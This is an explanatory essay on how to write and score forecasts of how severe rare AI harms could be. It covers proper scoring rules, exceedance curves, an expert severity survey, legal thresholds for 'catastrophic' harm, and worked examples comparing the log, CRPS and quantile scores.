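# How to score forecasts of the severity of AI harms that rarely or never occur

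## Likelihood, severity and the shortage of outcomes

People who forecast AI harms usually publish probabilities, such as the chance that an AI system helps someone release a pathogen by 2030 or that an AI-run cyberattack takes down a power grid. Such a forecast has two parts. Likelihood is the probability that a harm above a stated threshold occurs within a stated period, and severity is the size of the harm in a stated unit, such as deaths or dollars. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

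Forecasters have good ways of checking likelihoods for events that happen often, but severity mostly goes unchecked because nobody can measure the size of a harm until it happens. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey, 272 experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level between late 2025 and late 2030. If none reaches it by then, that would be some evidence that the probabilities were too high, but no evidence on whether a harm that did pass 1 million deaths would stop at 2 million or go on to 200 million.

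### Grading a yes-or-no forecast

A forecast question resolves when an observed outcome settles it under rules written beforehand. For example, "Will an AI-enabled cyberattack kill more than 100 people before the end of 2027?" resolves yes or no. A scoring rule then grades the forecaster's probability. The rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 sought a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

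The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. (Some authors double it, so that it runs from 0 to 2.) A little algebra shows why it rewards honesty. If the forecaster really believes the probability is q but reports p, the penalty they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

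The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 10% and reports 10% expects a penalty of 0.09; reporting zero raises it to 0.10, and reporting 30% raises it to 0.13. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between p and y, the person who believes 10% would do best by reporting zero, as would anyone else whose belief is under 50%. That would be a very bad incentive for rare harms, because forecasters would be rewarded for reporting no risk even when they believe there is some.

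To compare two forecasters, Waghmare and Ziegel average each one's scores over many questions and prefer the lower average. Many questions are needed because we learn almost nothing about whether 10% was a good estimate when someone gives a single harm a 10% chance and it doesn't happen. Proper scoring rules also exist for forecasts of the whole distribution of how severe a harm could be, but they need outcomes too.

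### One probability, two claims

A forecaster can state likelihood and severity together with an exceedance curve, which gives, for each size of harm, the probability that a harm at least that large occurs in the period. Insurers routinely use these curves. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, writes the curve as EP(x) = P(X > x), the probability that the loss X exceeds x.

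Nuclear engineers arrived at the same curve, which they called a "risk curve". In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) build it from a list of scenarios, each with a description, a probability and an amount of damage. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and keeps a running total of their probabilities from the worst to the mildest. On logarithmic axes, the curve flattens towards the probability of any damage at all when damage is low, and drops steeply near the maximum possible damage. The best-known early examples came from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

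Any point on such a curve splits into two factors. Let Y be the size of the harm, t the threshold and x some further amount:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x, given Y > t).

The factor P(Y > t) is the likelihood, the probability that a harm exceeds the threshold t. The other factor is the share of harms above t that exceed it by more than x. Its values for every x give the conditional severity, which is the probability distribution of a harm's size given that it has passed the threshold.

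If t is 1,000 deaths, one forecaster might think that a harm above t has a 10% chance of occurring this year, and that 1% of such harms would kill more than 100,000 people. Another might think that a harm above t has only a 1% chance of occurring, but that 10% of such harms would kill more than 100,000. Both forecasters would give a 0.1% probability of more than 100,000 deaths, even though they disagree about how likely a harm above t is and how severe it would be.

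Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call the two factors "occurrence" and "severity", and show that a bad forecast can pass a check of either one alone. If a forecaster's probabilities for all large harms are ten times too low, the likelihood is badly wrong, but the conditional severity is exactly right because the factor of ten cancels in the division. A forecast can also get the likelihood right on average and the severity wrong. In their example, the typical size of outcomes changes from one occasion to the next, and the forecaster varies the predicted size just as much but without knowing which occasions are the dangerous ones. The forecaster's probability that an outcome passes any given threshold is correct when averaged over occasions. But the outcomes that pass a high threshold come mostly from the dangerous occasions, so they repeatedly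 exceed the forecast.

### What an expected loss hides

Many risk analysts reduce the curve to one figure, the expected loss, by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths both give 100 expected deaths.

A 10% annual chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% annual chance of 100,000 deaths have the same expected loss, 100 deaths a year, but they call for different precautions. The first harm occurs about once a decade, so a government can plan hospital capacity for it, set up a compensation fund, and see within a working lifetime whether prevention is reducing the number of deaths. The second occurs about once in a thousand years, and sensible precautions would limit how far a single failure can spread and fund emergency reserves that may go unused for generations. There is also much less evidence about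 the second harm, because the chance of seeing it at least once in ten years is 1%, compared with 65% for the first. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "risk is probability times consequence" on these grounds and preferred "probability and consequence". The expected loss is only the mean of the risk curve, and they held that a single number was "not a big enough concept".

People also don't see two risks as equal just because their expected losses are equal. *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk* (Jackson and Kunreuther, 1981) compares two policies with the same expected loss, one that produces frequent small accidents and one that produces fewer accidents but more large ones. Risk-averse people prefer the frequent small accidents. Large parts of the public might even accept a higher expected loss in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe.

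Jackson and Kunreuther's main example is nuclear regulation, where an institution worked on likelihood and neglected severity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required reactors to carry an expensive emergency cooling system. Once it was satisfied with that system, it removed core overheating from the list of credible accidents it used to evaluate plants. This in effect set the probability to zero, so the Commission no longer had to estimate how bad such an accident would be. Jackson and Kunreuther point out that, as a result, nobody compared existing reactors with alternative designs that might have behaved better if the core did overheat.

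### Four kinds of harm

How far anyone can test a severity forecast depends on how often the harm supplies an outcome.

Some harms recur. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Its contents depend on what people notice and report, but a forecaster can still predict how severe next year's cases will be and then check. In medicine, the severity of some harms is already known. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of liver damage from new drugs. Doctors know what it looks like and how much harm it does, so the open question is how often a given dose causes it.

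Other harms are rare, and large earthquakes are the standard example. In the days before the earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, seismologists' models gave a probability of around one in a thousand for a shock above magnitude 5.5 in the area. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses that value in its calculations. Outcomes for such harms accumulate slowly. If severity has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large values are common enough to dominate the average, the few events on record may include none of them.

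Other harms have never happened. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. No such bomb has gone off in any city, so nobody can check the estimates against an outcome. Carpenter and colleagues class this as an event that someone has imagined but nobody has observed, as distinct from one that nobody has yet imagined. They also warn against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of taking the worst event in memory for the worst that can occur. Most catastrophic AI harms have also been imagined but not observed, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raises the further difficulty that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers that go into them.

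The last group is harms such as human extinction, which nobody could score afterwards. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, stress how slowly feedback arrives in this field. The most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and the questions that resolve quickly may have little bearing on the real worry. Extinction forecasts also have a problem beyond delay. Suppose several people forecast the probability of extinction by 2100. If anyone is alive in 2100 to score them, extinction did not happen. Each forecaster's Brier penalty is then p², where p is the probability they gave, so a forecast of zero scores best. The Brier rule is proper in theory, but in practice it favours the lowest forecast because a scorer can only ever observe one of the two outcomes.

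The same technology can fall under several of these headings, depending on where the forecaster sets the threshold. AI-assisted fraud that costs a victim a few thousand dollars happens repeatedly, but AI-assisted fraud has never brought down a national banking system. A good record of forecasting small frauds is weak evidence that someone's forecasts of a banking collapse can be trusted.

### How long silence takes to count

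One might hope that the absence of catastrophe would at least sort good forecasters from bad ones over time. It does, very slowly.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. In a year when nothing happens, the 1% forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.99, and the 0.1% forecaster had given it 0.999. The quiet year therefore favours the lower forecast by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. Serafini and colleagues use the logarithm of this same ratio when they compare forecasts under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 1.009 again. Someone who began undecided between the two forecasters would stand at 1.09 to 1 after a decade and about 2.5 to 1 after a century.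 To reach 20 to 1 takes

ln 20 ÷ ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331 years.

A single catastrophe would move the odds by a factor of ten in the other direction, enough to cancel the evidence from roughly 250 quiet years. Even if the annual probability of 0.1% is exactly right, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 330 years is about 28%.

Seismologists partly get round this by dividing the map into small cells and scoring every cell at once, but this helps less than one might expect. Serafini and colleagues work through a case with 10,000 cells, where one forecast gives each cell a probability of 0.001 and another gives each a third of that. The data favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 do. Any count in between is inconclusive, and even when the higher forecast is exactly right, the count exceeds 12 only about one time in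 five. A forecaster of global AI catastrophe has only one world to observe and gets one result a year. The 330-year figure also assumes that the annual probability stays fixed, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes as fast as AI.

All of this concerns likelihood, because the probability of a quiet year, 1 − P(Y > t), does not depend on conditional severity. If two forecasters both put the chance of the harm at 1% a year, but one expects about 2,000 deaths if it occurs and the other about 2 million, their scores will be identical after ten quiet years and after a thousand. Kaplan and Garrick faced a similar problem when critics of reactor studies asked about accidents nobody had thought of. They added an "other" category to the list of scenarios and treated the absence of such accidents so far as evidence, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in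 light of new information. This works for the frequency of the unknown accidents, but each scenario also needs an amount of damage, which cannot be estimated from years without an accident. Quiet years can affect a severity estimate only if the forecaster derives it from the same model as the likelihood. A long enough quiet period might then lead the forecaster to drop the model, and the severity estimate with it, but nobody would have learned how large the harm would have been.

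## Writing a severity forecast that can be settled

A severity forecast can't be settled until the harm occurs, because we can't tell how large a harm would be from years in which it doesn't happen. Many published forecasts would stay unsettled even then, because the forecasters never said exactly what they were counting. A forecaster can avoid this by specifying seven things in advance: the unit of harm, the threshold, the period, what counts as caused by AI, what to compare the harm with, who decides, and when the count closes.

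### Numbers instead of labels

Suppose a forecaster warns that an AI-run cyberattack on a hospital network would be "severe", and such an attack then kills 40 people. The forecaster will probably say the warning was right, but a critic can just as easily call it overblown, because nobody agreed beforehand how many deaths "severe" meant.

Suppose the forecaster had instead given exceedance probabilities: if such an attack happens, there is a 60% chance that it kills more than 10 people, a 15% chance of more than 100 deaths, and a 2% chance of more than 1,000. Forty deaths would settle all three claims, making the first true and the other two false. The Brier penalties would be 0.16, 0.0225 and 0.0004.

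The forecaster could also have fixed the probability and supplied the size, for example by giving an 85% chance that the attack kills no more than 100 people. The 85% quantile is then 100 deaths. Over many such forecasts, about 15% of outcomes should exceed the stated quantile, which anyone can check by counting.

A label can work too, but only if someone attaches numbers to it and the forecaster attaches a probability.

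### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, did both for 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

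For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, with no additional AI-specific precautions, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" harm. Its average probability of such harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. Under pragmatic mitigations that figure fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

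The levels cover ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, which publishes the results online, gives the whole scale. Four of its ten columns, slightly shortened, show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
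| Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
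| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level any of them reached. A data breach affecting 1.1 million people is therefore "severe", and so is an engineered virus that kills 900,000. If an expert puts 40% on "severe", a reader can't tell which of these the expert had in mind. The study acknowledges that the anchors may not be equivalent, and suggests that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the level for more than 100 million deaths rather than the level for more than 1 million.

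The dollar column also has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. In the pilot version, "catastrophic" losses began at $10 billion. The authors found that some risks already cost more than that every year, so they raised the lower limit to $100 billion but did not change the upper limit of "severe".

The reason for that change shows another ambiguity. Annual damage adds up many events, but the question asked only how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a given risk over five years. If AI-assisted fraud cost $20 billion a year, the losses would total $100 billion over five years even if no single event was large. An expert who added up the losses would call that catastrophic, but one who pictured a single event might not.

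Even the forecast period is slightly ambiguous. Experts saw the wording "the next 5 years (2025-2030)", but the period ends in September 2030 according to the study's methods section, so people would dispute whether a disaster in November 2030 counted.

The study also reports a mean severity for each risk, calculated by numbering the levels 1 to 5 and averaging them. No outcome can settle this mean, and it hides how likely the worst harms are. An expert who puts half the points on "minor" and half on "catastrophic" has a mean of 3.5, but so does an expert who sees no chance of catastrophe and splits the points evenly between "substantial" and "severe". In the results, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (developers racing one another) both have a mean of 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%.

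The authors describe their percentages as averages of what panel members believed, given this scale, horizon and pair of scenarios, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They use 10% only as a reference line for comparing risks, and they warn that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across it. They also caution against reading the 18 figures as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because the survey did not include that question and catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

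The averages also hide sharp disagreement about how much probability to assign to "catastrophic". An average of 20% could mean that everyone on the panel said 20%, or that a fifth said 100% and the rest said 0%.

The survey is a good record of which risks worry these experts most, but it would be hard to score in 2030. If one of the risks caused more than 1 million deaths, that would settle "catastrophic" as yes, but someone would have to check all ten columns to settle it as no, including whether the world had suffered a "global breakdown of truth and trust".

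### What the law calls catastrophic

Lawmakers use the same word for much smaller harms. California's Senate Bill 53, which is in force, covers frontier models, the most advanced AI models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) adds that the model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

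A forecast tied to New York's definition of "critical harm" in December 2025 now uses a definition that the state has repealed. The state's RAISE Act originally defined critical harm as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has the same thresholds as California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law with a nearly identical definition that takes effect on the same day.

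It is safer to use the text of these laws than a summary. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes California's threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would pass the statute's threshold but not the summary's.

The European Union's approach is harder to turn into a forecast. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since August 2, 2026. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that causes "a serious disruption" to critical infrastructure. But Latham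 & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. A forecaster who asks about "serious incidents under the code" therefore faces the same problem as with the word "severe" in the hospital attack example.

The American laws settle two points that the Delphi scale left open. The harm has to come from a single incident, so a forecaster can't reach $1 billion by adding up small frauds. New York's law also excludes falls in share value from property damage, which matters because a cyberattack can reduce a company's market value by billions without destroying anything.

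But the legal and Delphi thresholds are very far apart. "Catastrophic" starts at about 50 people in the statutes and 1 million in the survey, a ratio of 20,000, and the statutes count serious injuries as well as deaths. In dollars the ratio is 100. One person who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the legal sense and another who gives 10% in the survey's sense disagree enormously, and neither may notice. (Forecasting tournaments that set the bar higher still have produced much lower probabilities.)

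### Caused by AI, compared with what

Both state laws require a model to "materially contribute" to the harm, but neither law's definitions specify how much contribution is material, so a forecaster needs a more exact rule.

Suppose a group uses a chatbot to plan the release of a pathogen, and 3,000 people die. One rule would count all 3,000 deaths because an AI system was involved. A stricter rule would count them only if the attack would have failed without the chatbot. A third rule would count only the additional deaths caused by AI, so if the group would otherwise have killed 500 people in a cruder attack, the harm from AI is 2,500 deaths. All three rules are defensible, but whether the harm exceeds a threshold of 2,800 deaths depends on which one is used, so the forecaster has to choose before the event.

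Policymakers usually want to know what difference AI made, which is the hardest thing to establish because somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. The state laws include a limited comparison of this kind, excluding risks from information that a model provides if people could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general type.

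The Delphi survey shows how comparing scenarios can make a forecast impossible to settle. Its business-as-usual probabilities assume that organisations and governments add no further AI-specific mitigations, but New York and Illinois have arguably already added some. The probabilities under pragmatic mitigations are no easier to settle, because the survey described that scenario in a single sentence. The authors kept it short because a more specific description, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored people on numbers whose practical meaning is unclear even to experts. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

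### Percentages, odds and points

The form of the question can change the answer more than any of these choices. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered as a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the first median is 750,000 times the second.

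Because the institute introduced the odds and the examples together, its result can't separate their effects. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the institute's post about a tournament on global catastrophes, disagreed about which mattered more. One argued that people mostly see odds used for remote events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events like elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%. Another expected the examples to have the larger effect.

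An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the problem was probably smaller among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) were more used to working with probabilities. This seems plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the experts' estimates by a factor of 750.

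The Delphi survey's format could have had a similar effect. An expert who thought a catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance would have had to assign it one hundredth of a point out of 100. An expert with no clear view who spread the points evenly would have put 20% on "catastrophic", which is close to what the panel gave dangerous capabilities. The survey used one format throughout, so we can't tell from its results whether this happened. A simple precaution is to ask half the forecasters for percentages and half for odds, and publish both medians.

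A question's format can change what the forecast means. In another survey, the institute asked its panel to predict what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it both answer 30%. The critical post gives the example of a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. A person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, and a person who thinks it is 49% likely should answer about zero. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. A co-author of the report defended the question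 itself, saying that a panel's votes give the institute an outcome it can use to reward forecasters.

### Who decides

Many harms have no official count, so a panel is often the only way to settle a question about them. Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, relies on a "resolution council" whose members give their best estimate when no other source exists. The council might estimate how much computing power went into the largest AI training run.

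Having a council settle a question works when there is a fact to estimate, but works badly when the answer is a probability. For example, one of Sempere's questions is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's 2023 model). Sempere doubts that a council should settle this question, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

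Panels that judge severity have a further problem, which is that two careful people can read the same account of a harm and rate it differently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured this in a pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. MIT compared the pairs with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

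κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, which is usually described as "fair". At that score, their disagreement was still 69% of what chance would have produced.

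With two reviewers and ten incidents, the figure is imprecise. Kappa can also be low when most ratings fall on the same level, because chance then produces a lot of agreement. MIT attributes the disagreement to differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete incident reports and categories that require judgement. A panel that could interview witnesses and request documents might do better than reviewers who had only the reports. But the reviewers disagreed about harms that had already happened, and a forecaster should expect at least some of the same disagreement about a larger and more confusing event.

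A forecaster's score can depend heavily on which severity level the panel chooses. If a forecaster gave a 5% probability to "severe or worse", the Brier penalty is 0.0025 when the panel settles on "substantial" and 0.9025 when it settles on "severe". The reviewers in the pilot resolved their differences by discussion, which produces a single answer but hides how close the decision was. It would be better to have each panel member estimate the harm in deaths or dollars before any discussion, and to publish all the estimates. Readers could then see whether a forecaster's score depended on one person's judgement.

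Language models can also rate severity. In MIT's pilot, several matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. Models are cheap and can rate thousands of incidents, but when a report is incomplete, they lack the same facts a person would.

### When the count closes

Nobody can count a harm that goes unreported, and some of the evidence disappears early. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the European Commission wants developers to keep continuous records because signs of a coming incident are scattered and short-lived, and a system may overwrite them before the developer learns that anything went wrong.

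Under-reporting biases scores in favor of low probabilities. When a harm happens but never comes to light, the question about it resolves no, and whoever gave the lowest probability scores best. Under-reporting also makes the average recorded harm larger than the average real one, because people notice large harms more readily than small ones, and near misses least of all.

The new state laws will be of limited help in settling severity forecasts, because forecasters may be unable to learn how large any one incident was. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days of discovering them, and New York will allow 72 hours, but both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary from January 1, 2027, and New York's new AI office must do so a year later, but the information about incidents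 will be anonymised and aggregated. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the early design choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

Official counts can also change long after a disaster, even one that everybody noticed. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and at the end of that year the official death toll was 64. Researchers at George Washington University, working for the Puerto Rican government, later estimated that 2,975 more people died between September 2017 and February 2018 than would have been expected without the storm. The government adopted their figure in August 2018, raising the official toll about 46-fold. A separate household survey, led by researchers at Harvard, had estimated 4,645 excess deaths from the storm through the end of 2017, with an uncertainty range of about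 800 to 8,500.

A question about whether Hurricane Maria would kill more than 1,000 people would have resolved no in December 2017, when the toll was 64, and yes in September 2018, when the estimate was 2,975. The toll of 64 covered deaths that officials had individually linked to the storm. The later estimate also included people who died in the following months because they had no electricity or couldn't reach a doctor. An AI-run attack on a power grid or a hospital network would kill people in the same ways, and the early count would probably miss most of those deaths.

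A question should therefore specify whether it counts individually attributed deaths or excess deaths, and give two dates. The panel publishes a provisional answer on the first date, so that forecasters get some feedback, and a final answer on the second. Later revisions don't change the score. Waiting longer makes the count more accurate but leaves forecasters less time to learn from it. For excess deaths, a wait of at least a year or two seems sensible.

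### A question rewritten

"How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030?" is the sort of question that appears in many surveys. It has no unit and no threshold, and "by 2030" might or might not include the year 2030. It also gives no test for what AI caused and names nobody to judge. A version that could be settled might read:

What is the probability that a single AI-enabled cyberattack, starting between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2030, causes losses of more than (a) $1 billion, (b) $10 billion, (c) $100 billion?

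- Losses are what victims lose to theft, ransom payments, repairs and interrupted business in the 12 months after the attack starts, in 2026 US dollars. Falls in share prices don't count.
- Intrusions by the same group through the same software flaw count as one attack.
- An attack is AI-enabled if an AI system found the flaw, wrote the malicious code or carried out the intrusion. The whole loss then counts, with no deduction for what the attackers could have done without AI.
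- Three named people who made no forecast of their own vote on whether the attack was AI-enabled. Each then estimates the loss separately, and the middle estimate decides.
- They publish a provisional answer on June 30, 2031 and a final answer on December 31, 2032.

The rule on AI involvement is a compromise. It leaves open how much worse AI made the attack, because investigators can often find out which tools the attackers used but can only guess at what the same people would have done without them. A forecaster who cares about the difference AI makes could add a second question that subtracts the harm the attackers would have done without AI, though the panel will argue about how much to subtract.

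A forecaster might answer 30%, 6% and 0.6%. These answers imply that if the largest AI-enabled attack of the period costs more than $1 billion, there is a one in five chance that it costs more than $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion, for which the Delphi scale has no level, would settle (a) and (b) as yes and (c) as no.

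## Scoring a severity forecast against an outcome

Suppose two people forecast whether the worst AI-enabled attack on a hospital network will cause more than 50 deaths next year. Forecaster A gives a 10% chance, and forecaster B gives 2%.

They also disagree about how bad an attack above the threshold would be. Both model the death toll with a Pareto distribution, the simplest model of a heavy tail. If the toll exceeds the threshold t, the probability that it also exceeds a larger toll y is (t/y)^α, where α is the tail exponent. A's exponent is 1, so A expects one in ten attacks above the threshold to kill more than 500 people, which is ten times the threshold. B's exponent is 0.3, so B expects about half of them to kill that many.

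Then an attack kills 500 people. A had given a higher probability to an attack above the threshold, but B had expected such attacks to be larger. The scoring rule partly determines which forecast was better.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is

−ln f(y),

where y is the size of the harm that occurred and f(y) is the forecaster's probability density at that size, which here means probability per death. Lower is better. The score rewards a forecaster for putting a lot of probability on the size that occurred, and it doesn't matter where the rest of the probability went. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) calls this property "locality". The logarithmic score is the only smooth proper rule for continuous quantities that has it, apart from rescaled versions of the same score.

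The logarithmic score also separates likelihood from severity exactly. For any harm above the threshold, the density f(y) is the probability of passing the threshold multiplied by the density given that the harm has passed it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln f(y) = −ln P(Y > t) − ln f(y, given Y > t).

The term −ln P(Y > t) is the score for the likelihood, and the other term is the score for the conditional severity. If the harm doesn't exceed the threshold, we can score the likelihood alone, as −ln(1 − P(Y > t)).

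For a Pareto distribution, the conditional density is αt^α / y^(α+1). At 500 deaths this is 0.0002 for A and about 0.0003 for B, which gives these scores:

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold not passed | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| 500 deaths, likelihood | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| 500 deaths, severity | 8.52 | 8.11 |
| 500 deaths, total | 10.82 | 12.02 |

B scores 0.41 better on severity but worse overall, because the penalty for giving 2% to something that happened is 1.61 larger than the penalty for giving it 10%. With these two forecasts, B has the better severity score whenever more than about 280 people die, but the better total only above about 2,800 deaths.

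In a year when no attack passes the threshold, B scores better by 0.085. A scores better by 1.20 in the year of the attack that killed 500 people, so B would need about 14 years without an attack above the threshold to catch up. Anyone who graded the two forecasters only in the year of the attack would miss B's smaller gains in the other years.

The severity scores of 8.52 and 8.11 can't be interpreted on their own because they depend on the unit. If the forecasters had counted in thousands of deaths, both scores would be 6.9 lower. But the difference of 0.41 would stay the same, even if they had forecast the logarithm of deaths instead. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that any transformation that keeps the outcomes in order leaves the difference unchanged. That makes the logarithmic score a natural choice for harms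 that could kill anywhere from fifty to fifty million people.

The logarithmic score's main drawback is that a forecaster who gives zero probability to what happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. This is a practical problem when people submit forecasts as lists of simulated outcomes, because the true value may be missing from the list and so get zero probability. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) asked 13 teams to forecast monthly deaths in armed conflict, using between 15 and 1,000 simulated values for each forecast. They concluded that the raw logarithmic score would regularly produce infinite penalties.

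### Scores that measure distance

Hegre and colleagues chose the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, as their main measure:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the harm is no larger than x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual harm y was no larger than x and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier penalty for forecasting whether the harm is no larger than x, so the CRPS adds up the Brier penalties for every possible threshold.

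The CRPS rewards forecasters for putting probability near the outcome, even if they miss it. If 500 people die, someone who forecast exactly 400 gets a penalty of 100, and someone who forecast exactly 5,000 gets a penalty of 4,500. The logarithmic score would give both an infinite penalty. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this can make the CRPS seem lenient, and that whether leniency is a fault depends on the application. It can be a serious fault for catastrophic harms, because a forecaster who called a disaster impossible may be penalized only slightly more than one who gave it a small chance.

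Some forecasters state only a quantile. The quantile score grades a stated quantile q at level τ:

QS = 2(1{y < q} − τ)(q − y).

The quantile score rewards forecasters when outcomes exceed their stated quantiles as often as they should. If a forecaster puts the 85% quantile at 100 deaths, each death above 100 adds 1.7 to the penalty and each death short of 100 adds 0.3. A toll of 40 therefore gives a penalty of 18, and a toll of 500 gives a penalty of 680. With these unequal weights, forecasters do best by reporting the 85% quantile they believe, whereas with equal weights they would do best by reporting their median.

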